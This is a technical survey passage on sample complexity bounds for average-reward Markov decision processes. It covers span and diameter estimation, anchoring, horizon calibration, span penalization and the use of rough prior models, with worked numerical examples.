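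If R is below 0.5, the best policy goes to state 1 and stays. Starting elsewhere adds one step without reward, so H = 0.5. If R is above 0.5, the best policy goes to state 2 from everywhere. Starting in state 1 then adds an average of 1 + 1/p steps without reward, so H = R(1 + 1/p). With p = 0.001, H is 0.5 at R = 0.499 and about 501 at R = 0.501.

To estimate H, the learner therefore has to determine whether R is above or below 0.5. If each reward is 0 or 1, distinguishing R = 0.499 from R = 0.501 takes about 62,500 draws, and distinguishing R = 0.49999 from R = 0.50001 takes about 600 million. S, A and the smaller span are the same in both cases.

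The theorem covers any algorithm that, on every MDP, returns a number between H and H + Δ with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is below about 0.009. For any Δ and any number T, there is an MDP with three states, two actions and H = 0.5 on which the algorithm needs more than T samples on average. In the proof, p makes the two spans differ by Δ, and R is so close to 0.5 that T samples can't distinguish the two cases. An algorithm that stops early and correctly reports a small span in one case will report the same span in the other, where it is too small, with probability greater than δ.

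In this example the learner has to infer R from random rewards, whereas most of the theory assumes known rewards. Zurek and Chen proved in 2024 that the difficulty remains when rewards are known. For any n and T, they give two MDPs, each with four states and one action, that have spans 1 and T, and n draws per state-action pair are not enough to tell them apart with probability 3/4.

We can build such a pair from two coins. Each coin has a state for heads, which earns 1, and a state for tails, which earns nothing. The process keeps tossing one coin, switching to the other with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step. If both coins are fair, the span is 1, the difference between heads and tails. If one coin instead lands heads with probability 0.502, starting with that coin is worth an extra 0.002 per step for an effective 500,000 steps, which raises the span to about 1,000. Shrinking both the coin's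 advantage and the switching probability by the same factor leaves the span nearly unchanged but makes the advantage harder to detect.

Neither result shows that a good policy is hard to find. The coins have only one policy, so there is nothing to choose. In the three-state example with R = 0.499 or 0.501, the wrong policy loses only 0.001 per step. Estimating H can therefore be far harder than finding a good policy.

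### Estimating the diameter

The diameter is at least as large as H, so the reduction can use it as an upper bound, and unlike H it can be estimated. It depends only on travel times, so small changes in the rewards don't affect it. Tuynman and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work on reaching a goal state as quickly as possible.

The learner starts with a guess W for the diameter D and draws enough samples that, with high probability, the absolute errors in each row of the empirical table sum to at most 1/(4W). For every goal state, it then computes the shortest expected travel time under any table within this margin. If the longest of these optimistic times exceeds W, the learner doubles W and draws more samples. Otherwise it stops and adds a correction for the remaining error. With high probability, the result lies between D and 4D.

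This step needs accurate rows, not just accurate averages of one fixed value function. The errors in a row sum to about √(S/n) after n draws, and they have to be smaller than about 1/D, which takes on the order of SD² draws per pair. Running the reduction with the estimated diameter then brings the total to about

SAD/ε² + S²AD²

samples, ignoring logarithms. Tuynman and colleagues describe this as the first algorithm with such a guarantee that needs no prior knowledge of the MDP.

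With S = 100, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the reduction takes 1,000 draws per pair and estimating the diameter takes 10,000. Estimating the diameter takes fewer draws than the reduction only if ε is below 1/√(SD), or about 0.03. At ε = 0.01, the reduction takes 100,000 draws and the estimate still takes 10,000, so the total is close to the optimal D/ε².

The method works poorly when the diameter D is much larger than the span H. The machine that breaks down with probability 0.001 has H = 2 and D = 1,000, so the reduction uses at least 500 times as many samples as it would with the exact span. For the machine that arrives in a crate, D is infinite and the learner never stops doubling W.

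### A horizon of √n

Another option is to choose the horizon from the number of draws alone. In their 2024 paper on the plug-in approach, Zurek and Chen set it to about √n, where n is the number of draws per pair. The loss is then of order H/√n, which gives a total of

SA(H² + 1)/ε²

samples, up to logarithms, for every weakly communicating MDP. This was the first bound in terms of only S, A, H and ε for a learner that doesn't know H. The anchored iteration of Lee, Bravo and Cominetti later reached the same order with much less memory.

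The extra factor of H comes from the short horizon. Discounting alone can cause a loss of about (1−γ)H, which is H/√n here, even if the empirical MDP is exact. A longer horizon would reduce this loss, but sampling errors could then create large differences between the empirical values of different states. Zurek and Chen prove that these differences stay below 4(H + 1) as long as the horizon is at most about √(n(H + 1)). A learner needs to know H to use this limit, and otherwise can only be sure that a horizon of √n is safe.

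The shop from the earlier example has H = 10 and should move to a better site, but moving has the higher discounted value only for horizons above 73 steps. Up to constants and logarithms, a learner that doesn't know H uses a horizon of √n, which is 32 steps with n = 1,000 draws per pair. It therefore stays and loses 0.12 per step. A learner that knows H can use √(nH) = 100 steps and make the right choice with the same data. Without H, the learner needs about 5,300 draws per pair before √n reaches 73, even though the shop's transitions are deterministic.

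### Without a horizon to tune, or without a model

*Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Ying Jin, Gummadi, Zhou and Blanchet, 2024) raises Q-learning's discount factor during the run, so the horizon grows and the learner doesn't have to choose one. Zurek and Chen list its bound as SAτ⁸/ε⁸, which gives 10¹⁶ draws per state-action pair when τ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound also requires a finite uniform mixing time, which rules out even simple problems such as the two-state cycle.

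Neu and Okolo (2024) removed a primal-dual method's need for prior knowledge in *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization*. In the game described earlier, the size of each player's updates depends on the other player's values, so if the state values h grow, the updates of the frequencies μ can grow too, and the method may diverge. Jin and Sidford prevented this by confining h to a range based on τ. A range that is too small excludes the solution, and one that is too large slows convergence.

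Neu and Okolo use a penalty instead of a fixed range. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the starting point. It hardly affects small values but pulls large ones back strongly enough to offset the larger updates. (They credit Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2023, with a nearly identical idea.) For a general game of this kind, the error after T rounds is of order

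(squared distance from the starting point to the solution + 1)/√T,

and the method doesn't need to know that distance.

For average rewards, Zurek and Chen list the resulting bound as S²A² times the fourth power of the returned policy's span, divided by ε². With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁹ draws per state-action pair even if the span is only 10. The span could also be much larger than H, even when the returned policy is nearly optimal. In the three-state example with R = 0.499, always heading for state 2 loses only 0.001 per step but has a span of about 500, a thousand times H.

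### Anchoring

The plug-in approach can also solve the empirical MDP for the average reward without a discount factor. Zurek and Chen were the first to analyze this. Their original bound held only if the empirical MDP was weakly communicating, and it contained the logarithm of a horizon that neither H nor D limits. They removed both limitations by anchoring the empirical MDP, a technique that earlier papers had used mainly to speed up computation.

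Anchoring picks any state s₀ and gives every action a small extra chance of leading there:

P̂_anchored(s′ | s, a) = (1 − 1/n) P̂(s′ | s, a) + 1/n if s′ = s₀,

with no added term for other states. The process then jumps back to s₀ about once every n steps, so it can't have two separate groups of states that it never leaves. The result is closely related to discounting. If V̂ is a policy's value function in the empirical MDP at a horizon of n steps, then V̂(s₀)/n is the policy's gain in the anchored MDP and V̂ is a bias function for it. Anchoring therefore amounts to using a horizon of n, far longer than the √(nH) of the reduction, and it doesn't require H.

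With Ĥ for the span of the optimal policy in the anchored empirical MDP, the loss is at most of order

√( (H + Ĥ + 1)/n ),

up to logarithms. Ĥ depends on the draws, so this isn't yet a bound in terms of the true MDP. But Zurek and Chen prove that once n exceeds the order of D, up to logarithms, the diameter of the empirical MDP is very probably at most 14D. This limits Ĥ to the order of D and gives SAD/ε² samples for every ε, without the S²AD² that estimating the diameter costs.

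To get a bound in τ, Zurek and Chen also add a random amount of at most 1/n to each reward, because they could not show that the empirical MDP mixes quickly when n is small. Li and colleagues did much the same for discounted problems. The bound can then use the span of the returned policy in the true anchored MDP, which is of order τ. With a perturbation of at most 1/(2n²), a single algorithm achieves both SAD/ε² and SAτ/ε² without knowing D or τ.

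The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The last column uses S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 0.1, with H, D, τ and the span of the returned policy all equal to 10.

| Method | Draws per pair | Constant it must know | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reduction | H/ε² | Upper bound on H | Weakly communicating | 1,000 |
| Diameter estimate, then reduction | D/ε² + SD² | None | Finite D | 11,000 |
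| Horizon of √n | H²/ε² | None | Weakly communicating | 10,000 |
| Q-learning with a growing horizon | τ⁸/ε⁸ | None | Finite τ | 10¹⁶ |
| Saddle-point method with a penalty | SA × (span of returned policy)⁴/ε² | None | Weakly communicating | 10⁹ |
| Anchored plug-in | D/ε² | None | Finite D | 1,000 |
| Anchored plug-in, perturbed rewards | The smaller of D/ε² and τ/ε² | None | Finite D or τ | 1,000 |
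| Direct plug-in | D/ε² | None | Finite D | 1,000 |

Setting all the constants equal hides how much the choice between H² and D can matter. For the reliable machine, with H = 2, D = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 400 draws per pair for a horizon of √n and 100,000 for the direct plug-in approach.

### The direct plug-in approach

The direct plug-in approach needs no discount factor, anchor or perturbation. The learner draws n samples from every pair and computes a bias-optimal policy of the empirical MDP. Such a policy has the highest gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. Theorem 4.3 in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* by Zurek and Chen covers every MDP with diameter at most D. With probability at least 1−δ, every deterministic bias-optimal policy of the empirical MDP loses at most

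54 √( D log(24S³A/δ) / n )

in gain in the true MDP. The empirical optimal gain is also within this distance of the true one. Solving for n gives a total of order SAD log(SA/δ)/ε², since the S³ at most triples the logarithm. This matches the lower bound for oblivious sampling up to a constant factor.

With 100 states, 10 actions, D = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 65 million draws per pair. The theorem for the discounted reduction requires 7.7 billion at H = 10, about 120 times as many, even though that learner knows the span. This gap is due more to how the bounds were proved than to the algorithms themselves.

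The theorem also extends to weakly communicating MDPs if D is the diameter of only the set of states that the process can't leave once it enters. For the machine in a crate, that set consists of the working and broken states, so D is 10 instead of infinite.

The proof treats the average reward as the limit of discounted rewards as γ approaches 1. With n draws per state-action pair, only finitely many empirical MDPs are possible. Each of them, and the true MDP, has a threshold for γ above which (1−γ) times the value is almost the gain and bias-optimal policies are almost optimal for the discounted reward. The largest of these finitely many thresholds works for all the MDPs, and the learner never has to compute it.

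The corresponding horizon can be very large. Earlier discounted bounds contain its logarithm, so they give no bound in terms of D. Residual bracketing removes the logarithm, but the horizon still appears in the second term of Bernstein's inequality, which is proportional to the range of the values divided by n. Zurek and Chen replace the full range, 1/(1−γ), with the largest difference between states' values, and show that this difference is of order D.

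This is easy for the true optimal values, because they differ by at most 2H between states, and H is at most D. The argument for the empirical values takes three steps.

The proof begins by showing that the empirical MDP also has a diameter of order D. Each state has an auxiliary problem that rewards only reaching that state. Some policy reaches it quickly in the true MDP and so has a high value there. The empirical value is close to the true one by the discounted theorem, so the state must also be quickly reachable in the empirical MDP.

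The bracketing argument uses copies of the empirical MDP in which a state s has a fixed value u. Its old comparison of variances between two copies contains the horizon and must change. Suppose the values in the two copies differ by at most x, and by m on average at the next state. The variance of this difference is at most x − m times its span. The Bellman residual φ rises by at least x − m from one copy to the other, so

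variance of the difference ≤ (rise in φ) × (sum of the two copies' spans),

and the horizon has disappeared.

It remains to limit those spans. In the empirical MDP, every state can reach s in about D steps, so in a copy no state is worth much less than u − D. Other states could still be worth far more than s if u is very low. The proof therefore uses only values of u within order D of the highest value in the copy. If some u satisfies this, so does every larger one, because raising u by some amount raises no other value by more than that. The actual empirical value of s is also in this range, since s can itself reach the best state in about D steps. The lower endpoint of the bracket can therefore stay inside the range, and the one-step error is at most

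√(vℓ/n) + Dℓ/n,

where v is the variance of the next state's empirical value and ℓ is a constant times log(SA/δ).

Anchoring still has some practical advantages. The anchored version without perturbation tolerates planning errors of up to 1/(3n²) in the gain and the bias, while Theorem 4.3 requires an exactly bias-optimal policy. Anchoring also guarantees that undiscounted value iteration converges.

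"Without knowing D" also means less than it may seem to. The learner can run the algorithm on any budget without D, but it can't tell from the theorem how large a budget it needs for a given ε. Tuynman and colleagues offer a stopping rule for this purpose. For any guess b at the bias, the learner computes

r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) b(s′) − b(s)

for every pair, adds or subtracts a margin for sampling error, and keeps the highest result in each state. As in anchored iteration, the lowest of these numbers (with the margins subtracted) limits the chosen policy's gain from below, and the highest (with the margins added) limits the optimal gain from above. The learner stops when the two limits are within ε. The rule is valid for any b and any sampling method. With uniform sampling, however, the proven number of samples grows with the square of a constant that is usually larger than H, and it includes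 an extra factor of S.

### Why D can't simply become H

For the direct plug-in approach, H cannot replace D in general. The counterexample in Zurek and Chen's 2024 paper is a different MDP for each n, with two states and two actions. At n = 1,000, one state pays 0.5 per step to a learner that stays. The other, richer state pays 0.501 but drops the process back into the first with probability 0.001 per step. A learner in the first state can try to reach the richer one, but it earns nothing while trying and succeeds with probability 0.001 per step. (The second action in the richer state earns nothing and has the same chance of a drop.)

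The best policy stays in the first state and has a gain of 0.5. Starting in the richer state earns an extra 0.001 per step for 1,000 steps on average, so H = 1. The diameter is 1,000.

A thousand draws from the richer state's better action include no drop about 37% of the time. In the empirical MDP, the richer state then gives a reward of 0.501 per step forever. If the draws also include at least one successful attempt to reach that state, the empirical optimal policy gives up the reward of 0.5 per step and keeps trying, because a higher long-run average outweighs any finite wait. In the true MDP, this policy spends half its time trying and averages a reward of 0.2505 per step. Both conditions hold in about 23% of data sets. Zurek and Chen count only those in which all the other frequencies are exactly right, and get a probability of at least 4% and a loss of at least 0.2 for every n above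 10. A bound of order √(H/n), even with a logarithmic factor, would require the loss to shrink to zero as n grows.

This doesn't violate Theorem 4.3, because D equals n here and the theorem's bound is above 1. For any one of these MDPs, the mistake also disappears with more data. At D = 1,000, the chance of seeing no drop in 10,000 draws is about 1 in 22,000. So Zurek and Chen claim only that H cannot replace D throughout the range where n is much smaller than D.

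The learner makes this mistake only if its horizon exceeds about 500,000 steps. At shorter horizons, staying where it is has a higher discounted value in the misleading empirical MDP than trying to reach the richer state. A learner that knows H = 1 would use a horizon of about 32 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and would stay. The anchored version, with its horizon of 1,000, would also stay, and Ĥ would be only 1. The learner can therefore avoid this failure without knowing the exact span, as long as it keeps the horizon from becoming too long. Horizon calibration, which Zurek and Chen introduced in 2025, chooses the horizon from the data.

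## Can an algorithm reach the best average-reward bound without knowing the span?

In 2025 Zurek and Chen gave the first algorithms that reach the bound, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the span H. They need only about SAH/ε² samples on any weakly communicating problem. Their bounds contain H + 1 instead of H, which matters only when the span is small. In their method, called horizon calibration, the learner solves the same empirical MDP at several horizons, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each resulting policy's gain, and keeps the policy with the highest lower bound.

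### What the horizon has to balance

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the discounted reduction with n draws per state-action pair loses at most

(1−γ)H + √((H+1)/n) + 1/((1−γ)n).

in gain. The square root is the rate the learner is aiming for. As before, a longer horizon shrinks the first term and increases the last, and the table adds up these two for n = 10,000.

| Horizon | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
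|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 512 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2,048 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 8,192 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

A learner that knows H can choose a horizon of about √(n(H+1)), which is close to the best one in each column, but one that doesn't know H can't tell which column applies.

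To choose between policies, however, the learner only needs to know how much each one earns, not how far it falls short of the best. As in the discounted reduction, a policy's gain is at least 1−γ times its lowest discounted value, and this bound doesn't contain H.

### Choosing the horizon from the data

The algorithm for a fixed dataset tries every horizon that is a power of two between √n and n. With n = 10,000, it tries seven, from 128 to 8,192. It doesn't need shorter ones because √(n(H+1)) is never below √n. Horizons above n would help only if H + 1 exceeded n, and then the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

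For each horizon, the learner computes the optimal values V̂ of the empirical MDP to within 1/n, along with a policy that is equally close to optimal there. It then computes

L(γ) = (1−γ) min V̂(s) − 2(1−γ)/n − α √( (span(V̂) + 1 + 3/n) / n ),

where span(V̂) is the largest difference between two states' values. The parts of the formula have the following roles:

- (1−γ) min V̂(s) is what the policy would be sure to earn per step if the empirical MDP were exact.
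- 2(1−γ)/n, together with the 3/n under the root, allows for planning errors.
- The square root allows for sampling errors, and it depends on the span of V̂ instead of the horizon.
- α is a logarithmic factor, 96 √(log(24SAn⁵/δ)) × log₂ log₂(n+4), which makes the bound hold for all horizons at once with probability at least 1−δ.

The learner returns the policy with the highest L(γ).

The shop from the earlier example earns 0.38 per step and could earn 0.5 after a move of 20 unpaid steps. We now also assume that it can turn back at once during the move. Its transitions are deterministic, so the empirical MDP is exact. The table uses n = 1,000 and sets α to 1 to show how the choice works.

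| Horizon | Best policy | (1−γ) × lowest value | Span of values | Deduction | L(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Stay | 0.380 | 3.8 | 0.070 | 0.310 |
| 64 | Stay | 0.380 | 7.7 | 0.093 | 0.287 |
| 128 | Move | 0.427 | 9.3 | 0.101 | 0.326 |
| 256 | Move | 0.462 | 9.6 | 0.103 | 0.359 |
| 512 | Move | 0.481 | 9.8 | 0.104 | 0.377 |

The learner picks the horizon of 512 and moves. With the same amount of data, the earlier method, which always uses a horizon of about √n, would stay.

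The theorem's α is about 2,000 here, though, and at that value the deductions alone determine the learner's choice. It picks the smallest span and stays. It moves only once n exceeds 4,096, when every horizon on its list is long enough, so in this example the algorithm as stated hardly improves on a horizon of √n.

### Theorem 1 and the certificate

Theorem 1 covers every weakly communicating MDP. With probability at least 1−δ, the returned policy π̂ and the number ρ̂, which is the larger of zero and the best L(γ), satisfy

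ρ^π̂ ≥ ρ̂ ≥ ρ* − 30 α² √( (H+1)/n ).

The proof compares the learner's choice with a horizon that the learner can't identify. If n is at least 16(H+1), some horizon on the list lies between √(n(H+1)) and twice that. At this horizon, the span of V̂ is at most of order α²(H+1), so L(γ) is close to the optimal gain. The learner picks the highest L(γ) on the list, which is at least as large as the value at this horizon. For smaller n, the right-hand side of the bound is negative, so the bound holds trivially.

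The shop's owner can compute ρ̂, a lower bound on what the policy will earn, from the data alone. Earlier theorems for a known span bounded the loss in terms of H, so their guarantee was only as reliable as the value of H that someone supplied.

With the theorem's constants, the certificate needs a lot of data. For 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, α is about 2,750 at n = 10,000. The deduction is then at least 27, and no gain exceeds 1, so ρ̂ is zero. At this problem size, ρ̂ can't be positive until about 19 million draws per pair. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 when H = 10, Theorem 1 needs about 9 × 10²¹ draws per pair, while the 2026 theorem for a known span needs 7.7 billion. Zurek and Chen took α from their 2024 analysis without trying to optimize it, and conjecture that a smaller value would work.

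### Knowing when to stop

In the other setting, the learner has a target accuracy ε and should use as few samples as possible. It could keep doubling its dataset, but it can't decide when to stop from a lower bound on its policy's gain alone. A lower bound of 0.42 is excellent if the optimal gain is 0.43 but poor if it is 0.9. The learner therefore also needs an upper bound on the optimal gain, which has to hold for every policy.

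The older reduction gives such a bound, but in terms of H: the optimal gain is within (1−γ)H of (1−γ)V*(s) in every state. Zurek and Chen replaced this with

(1−γ) min V*(s) ≤ ρ* ≤ (1−γ) max V*(s).

To prove the upper bound on the optimal gain, note that the gain of the average-reward optimal policy is 1−γ times an average of its discounted values. None of these values exceeds V* in the same state, so the gain is at most 1−γ times the largest V*. For the machine that breaks down, V* takes the values 8.59 and 7.03 at γ = 0.9, so the optimal gain is between 0.703 and 0.859. At γ = 0.99 the bounds are 0.820 and 0.836, and the true gain is 0.833.

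The distance between the limits is 1−γ times the span of V*. That span never exceeds 2H, so the new bound is at most twice as wide as the old one was on either side. Unlike H, the learner can estimate it from data at the horizons it uses. Replacing V* with the empirical values gives

U(γ) = (1−γ) max V̂(s) + 5(1−γ)/n + 2α²/((1−γ)n) + 4α √( (span(V̂) + 1 + 3/n) / n ).

The term 2α²/((1−γ)n) has no counterpart in L(γ). The lower bound concerns a policy the learner already has, and that policy's empirical values limit its sampling error. The upper bound concerns the true optimal values, which could have a larger span than the empirical ones, and the extra term accounts for this difference.

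The algorithm draws 2 samples per pair, then 4, then 8, and so on. After each round it computes U(γ) − L(γ) for every horizon on the list and stops when the smallest of these widths is at most ε. Zurek and Chen divide δ among the rounds so that all the bounds hold simultaneously, which keeps them valid even though the data determine when the algorithm stops. The algorithm can also take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from different horizons and rounds, which can only make it stop sooner.

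According to Theorem 2, with probability at least 1−δ the algorithm stops after at most

N = 4C₁ × ((H+1)/ε²) × log³( C₂SA(H+1)/(δε) )

draws per pair, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants, and returns a policy and two numbers that satisfy L ≤ ρ^π̂ ≤ ρ* ≤ U and U − L ≤ ε. The doubling costs little, since all the earlier rounds together use fewer samples than the last one. The constants are again enormous: in the proof, C₁ is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

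The anchored iteration of Lee, Bravo and Cominetti also stops by itself without knowing H, but its bound has the extra factor of H.

### Why this doesn't require an estimate of H

A learner can do as well as if it knew H, even though estimating H can take arbitrarily many samples, as the last section showed. It only has to certify its policy's average reward, and it doesn't need the span for that. Tuynman and colleagues had already pointed out that their impossibility theorem left room for such an algorithm.

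In the two-coin example from the last section, H is 1 if both coins are fair and about 1,000 if one lands heads with probability 0.502. A learner given H would use a horizon of about 140 in the first case and 3,160 in the second.

With 10,000 draws per state, the two coins' estimated averages typically differ by about 0.005 by chance. Their estimated values therefore differ by about 0.6 at a horizon of 128 and by about 41 at 8,192. With α = 1, the deduction for sampling error rises from 0.016 to 0.066 between these horizons, so the learner chooses a horizon of 128 or 256 whether or not one coin is biased. In both cases it certifies a gain of about 0.48, while the true gain is 0.5 or 0.501.

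In general, the horizon that minimizes U(γ) − L(γ) is at most of order √(n(H+1)), up to logarithms, but can be far shorter. Squaring this horizon and dividing by n therefore gives a rough lower bound on H + 1, but no upper bound. Zurek and Chen suggest that it may be possible to infer H from the horizon in problems where a good policy is as hard to find as the worst-case bound allows. If so, the span is hard to estimate only in other problems.

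### Penalizing the span

Horizon calibration still compares policies in a limited way. At each horizon it considers only the optimal policy of the empirical MDP, which may have a large span even though a simpler policy is almost as good. Ideally, the learner would choose the policy and the horizon together to maximize

(1−γ) min V̂^π(s) − √( (span(V̂^π) + 1) / n ).

This resembles sample variance penalization, a statistical method that selects an option with a slightly worse average if its uncertainty is much lower. Searching through all policies would take too long, and a sampling bound covering all of them at once would be larger by a factor of about √S.

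Zurek and Chen's empirical span penalization algorithm instead searches over a limit M on the span, trying M = 4, 8, 16, ... up to about n. For each M, it runs value iteration with a horizon proportional to √(nM)/α, and after every update it lowers any value more than M above the lowest value to exactly M above it. This cap comes from a 2018 paper by Fruit and colleagues on learning without a simulator. Capping can't widen the gap between two sets of value estimates, so the iteration still converges to a single solution.

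The capped values may not belong to any policy. For instance, if there is only one action and its values have a large span, no policy has values within the limit. The algorithm therefore lowers rewards wherever the cap applies, until the capped values are the exact values of its policy under the lowered rewards. The policy's actual rewards are at least as high, so a lower bound computed from the capped values remains valid.

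The earlier shop with old stock earns 1 per step until the stock runs out and 0.5 forever after. At a horizon of 100 with M = 4, the algorithm still recommends selling the stock, but it counts each sale as 0.544 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the guaranteed gain of 0.5, and it keeps the span in the calculation at 4. Under horizon calibration with n = 10,000, the span would be at least 57.

Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the returned policy and its certificate satisfy

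ρ^π̂ ≥ ρ̂ ≥ ρ^π − 10 α √( (span(h^π) + 1) / n )

for every policy π whose gain is the same from all states. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because the learner does about as well as if an oracle had told it which policy offers the best compromise between gain and span. Choosing the optimal policy for π gives a bound of the same form as Theorem 1, but with α in place of α². For H = 10 and a loss of 0.1 in the running example, this reduces the requirement from 9 × 10²¹ draws per pair to about 5 × 10¹².

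The inequality is most useful when a slightly worse policy has a much smaller span. Suppose a shop can earn 0.5 per step in its own district. One unpaid step takes it to a second district, where quiet spells at 0.5 per step alternate with busy spells at 0.52, each lasting 100,000 steps on average. It can return in one unpaid step during a busy spell. Staying in the second district is optimal and earns 0.51 per step. Starting there in a busy spell is worth about 1,000 more than starting in a quiet one, so H is about 1,000. Always returning to the first district earns 0.5 per step and has a span of only 0.5.

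Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound in terms of H requires about 400,000 draws per pair for a target loss of 0.05. The simple policy loses 0.01, which leaves 0.04 for sampling error and requires about 940 draws per pair (1.5/0.04²). Longer spells would increase the saving without limit. Zurek and Chen argue that such cases are common in practice, where the optimal policy is often very complicated and a simple rule does nearly as well.

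Theorem 4 applies only to a fixed dataset. A learner that stops sampling early because it has found a simple policy would still need an upper bound on the optimal gain, and U(γ) depends on the span of the optimal values.

### How much computation it takes

Both methods run in polynomial time because they call a planner only about log n times and never search through policies one by one. With n = 10,000, horizon calibration by value iteration takes roughly 300,000 rounds in total, about half of them for the longest horizon. In the running example, each round goes through at most 100,000 table entries, so the calculation should take about a minute on an ordinary computer.

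However, the longest horizon is close to n, so the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the dataset. Plain value iteration would be impractical at the sample sizes the theorems require, but the learner may use any planner accurate to 1/n. Span penalization needs fewer rounds at the same n because its horizons are shorter by a factor of about α.

### Robust problems and learning without a simulator

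Two papers from 2026 take these ideas further. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, judge a policy by its lowest gain under any transition probabilities within a distance σ of the true ones. There are now two spans, H₀ for the ordinary problem and H_σ for the robust one, and either can be the larger. Their learner calibrates the horizon and also decides from the data whether to solve the ordinary or the robust problem. Up to logarithms, it needs

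min(H₀, H_σ)/ε² draws per pair if ε is above the order of σH₀, and (min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²)/ε² otherwise.

Yang and colleagues prove that no method can do better, even one given both spans. With σ = 0.01 and both spans equal to 100, robustness doubles the samples needed. The result assumes that, under any allowed transition probabilities, every policy eventually settles into a single group of states.

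The stopping rule also works for a learner that has no simulator and must collect its data in one uninterrupted run. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, uses the same test, U − L ≤ ε, for problems with a finite diameter D. Equal numbers of draws from every pair would force the learner to keep traveling to places that are hard to reach. Wang's learner first explores, favoring actions it has rarely tried, and then collects draws roughly in proportion to how often it visited each pair. The total number of steps, up to logarithms, is

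SA(H+1)/ε² + SAD/ε + D × (sum over all pairs of the smaller of D and the number of possible next states).

With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10, D = 100, ε = 0.01 and two possible next states per state-action pair, the three terms are 110 million, 10 million and 200,000. The learner takes about 9% more steps than the 110 million simulator calls in the corresponding formula, and it doesn't need to be given H or D.

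### The remaining logarithms

For a learner that knows H, the only logarithmic factor in the best bound is log(SA/δ), while Theorem 2 has the cube of a logarithm that also grows with H and 1/ε. Most of this difference comes from the sampling bounds available in 2025 rather than from calibration. Zurek and Chen (2026) note that the sharper bounds from residual bracketing would also work inside the calibration algorithms.

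One extra term would remain because the learner compares about log n horizons. Making all their bounds hold at once adds the logarithm of the number of horizons, about log log n. With n = 10¹⁰ there are 17 horizons, which adds 2.8 to a logarithm of about 12 in the running example. With n = 10²⁰ there are 33, which adds 3.5. For a fixed problem, the guaranteed loss would shrink like √(log log n / n) instead of 1/√n.

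Zurek and Chen leave open whether a better method could avoid this term. The known lower bounds also apply to learners that know H, so they don't show that knowing the span helps when a simulator is available. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) proved in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that knowing the span does help a learner whose rewards count while it is still exploring.

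## How much is prior knowledge worth?

A rough model of the problem can save many samples, but only if it is accurate enough to rule out most of the actions. When the learner has a simulator, knowing the span H reduces the number of samples by at most logarithmic factors, because horizon calibration reaches the same rate without knowing H. Knowing the span helps more when the learner has to explore by acting and loses reward whenever it tries a bad action.

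### Ruling out actions with a rough model

Engineers often have a model before they collect any data, such as a design calculation for a robot that gets the friction slightly wrong. Feng and colleagues studied a discounted learner that has a complete but inaccurate MDP and can draw samples from the true one. The learner knows a number β bounding the error. For every state-action pair, the absolute differences between the inaccurate and true transition probabilities sum to at most β, and the rewards differ by at most β.

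Together, these errors change the value of a single step by at most β/(1−γ). They accumulate over the horizon, so the optimal action values of the two MDPs differ by at most β/(1−γ)². Suppose the rough model rates an action at least 2β/(1−γ)² below the best action in the same state. Even if the model overrates the best action and underrates the other one as much as β allows, the other one is still no better. The learner can therefore plan in the rough model, delete all such actions and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. If N state-action pairs remain, it needs about

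N/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples instead of SA/((1−γ)³ε²). (The exact threshold is lower by ε(1−γ)/2, because a policy that gives up this much at every step loses only ε/2 in total.)

In the running example with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, a model with β = 0.002 gives a threshold of 40. Suppose that in each state the model rates two actions within 10 of the best one and the other seven at least 45 below it. Then N is 300, and the learner needs 3 × 10⁸ samples instead of 10⁹ at ε = 1.

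This takes a very accurate model. No two values differ by more than 100 here, so the method can't delete anything unless β is below 0.005. Learning such a model by sampling would take more samples than solving the problem from scratch. Estimating every row to within 0.002 takes about S/β², or 2.5 × 10⁷, draws per pair, compared with 10⁶ to solve the problem directly. The model therefore has to come from another source, such as physics or a manufacturer's records.

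The threshold is also stricter than necessary. For the machine that breaks down, at γ = 0.9, servicing is worth 0.03 less than running. To rule out servicing, β must be below 0.00015, which requires knowing the breakdown probability to within 0.00007. Yet running would still be better even if all three probabilities (breakdown with servicing, breakdown without it, and repair) were wrong by 0.01.

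### When the number of remaining actions decides the cost

Feng and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, but it counts only actions within a smaller distance of the best one. In their hard problems, each action leads to its own state, which earns 1 per step until the process drops out for good. Suppose the rough model gives the best action a probability of 0.9985 of staying in its state at each step, which makes it worth 87.1. With β = 0.002, each staying probability can be wrong by 0.001, because the equal error in the probability of dropping out also counts toward β. The true staying probability for that action could then be 0.9975, and an action rated at 0.9965 could have the same true probability. The rough model values this second action at 74.3, which is 12.8 less than the best.

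In this example, the learner has to test every action rated less than about 12.8 below the best and can ignore those rated at least 40 below. The upper and lower bounds agree if no action falls between these limits, as with the gaps of 10 and 45 above. The lower bound applies only to very accurate learning, which here means ε below about 0.001 when values can be as large as 100.

The learner needs no samples if the rough model rules out all but one action in every state, because the model's optimal policy is then good enough in the true MDP. If all actions in each state are equally good in the rough model, the learner needs as many samples as it would without the model, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Between these extremes, the model reduces the number of samples by a factor of SA/N, but that number still grows with 1/ε².

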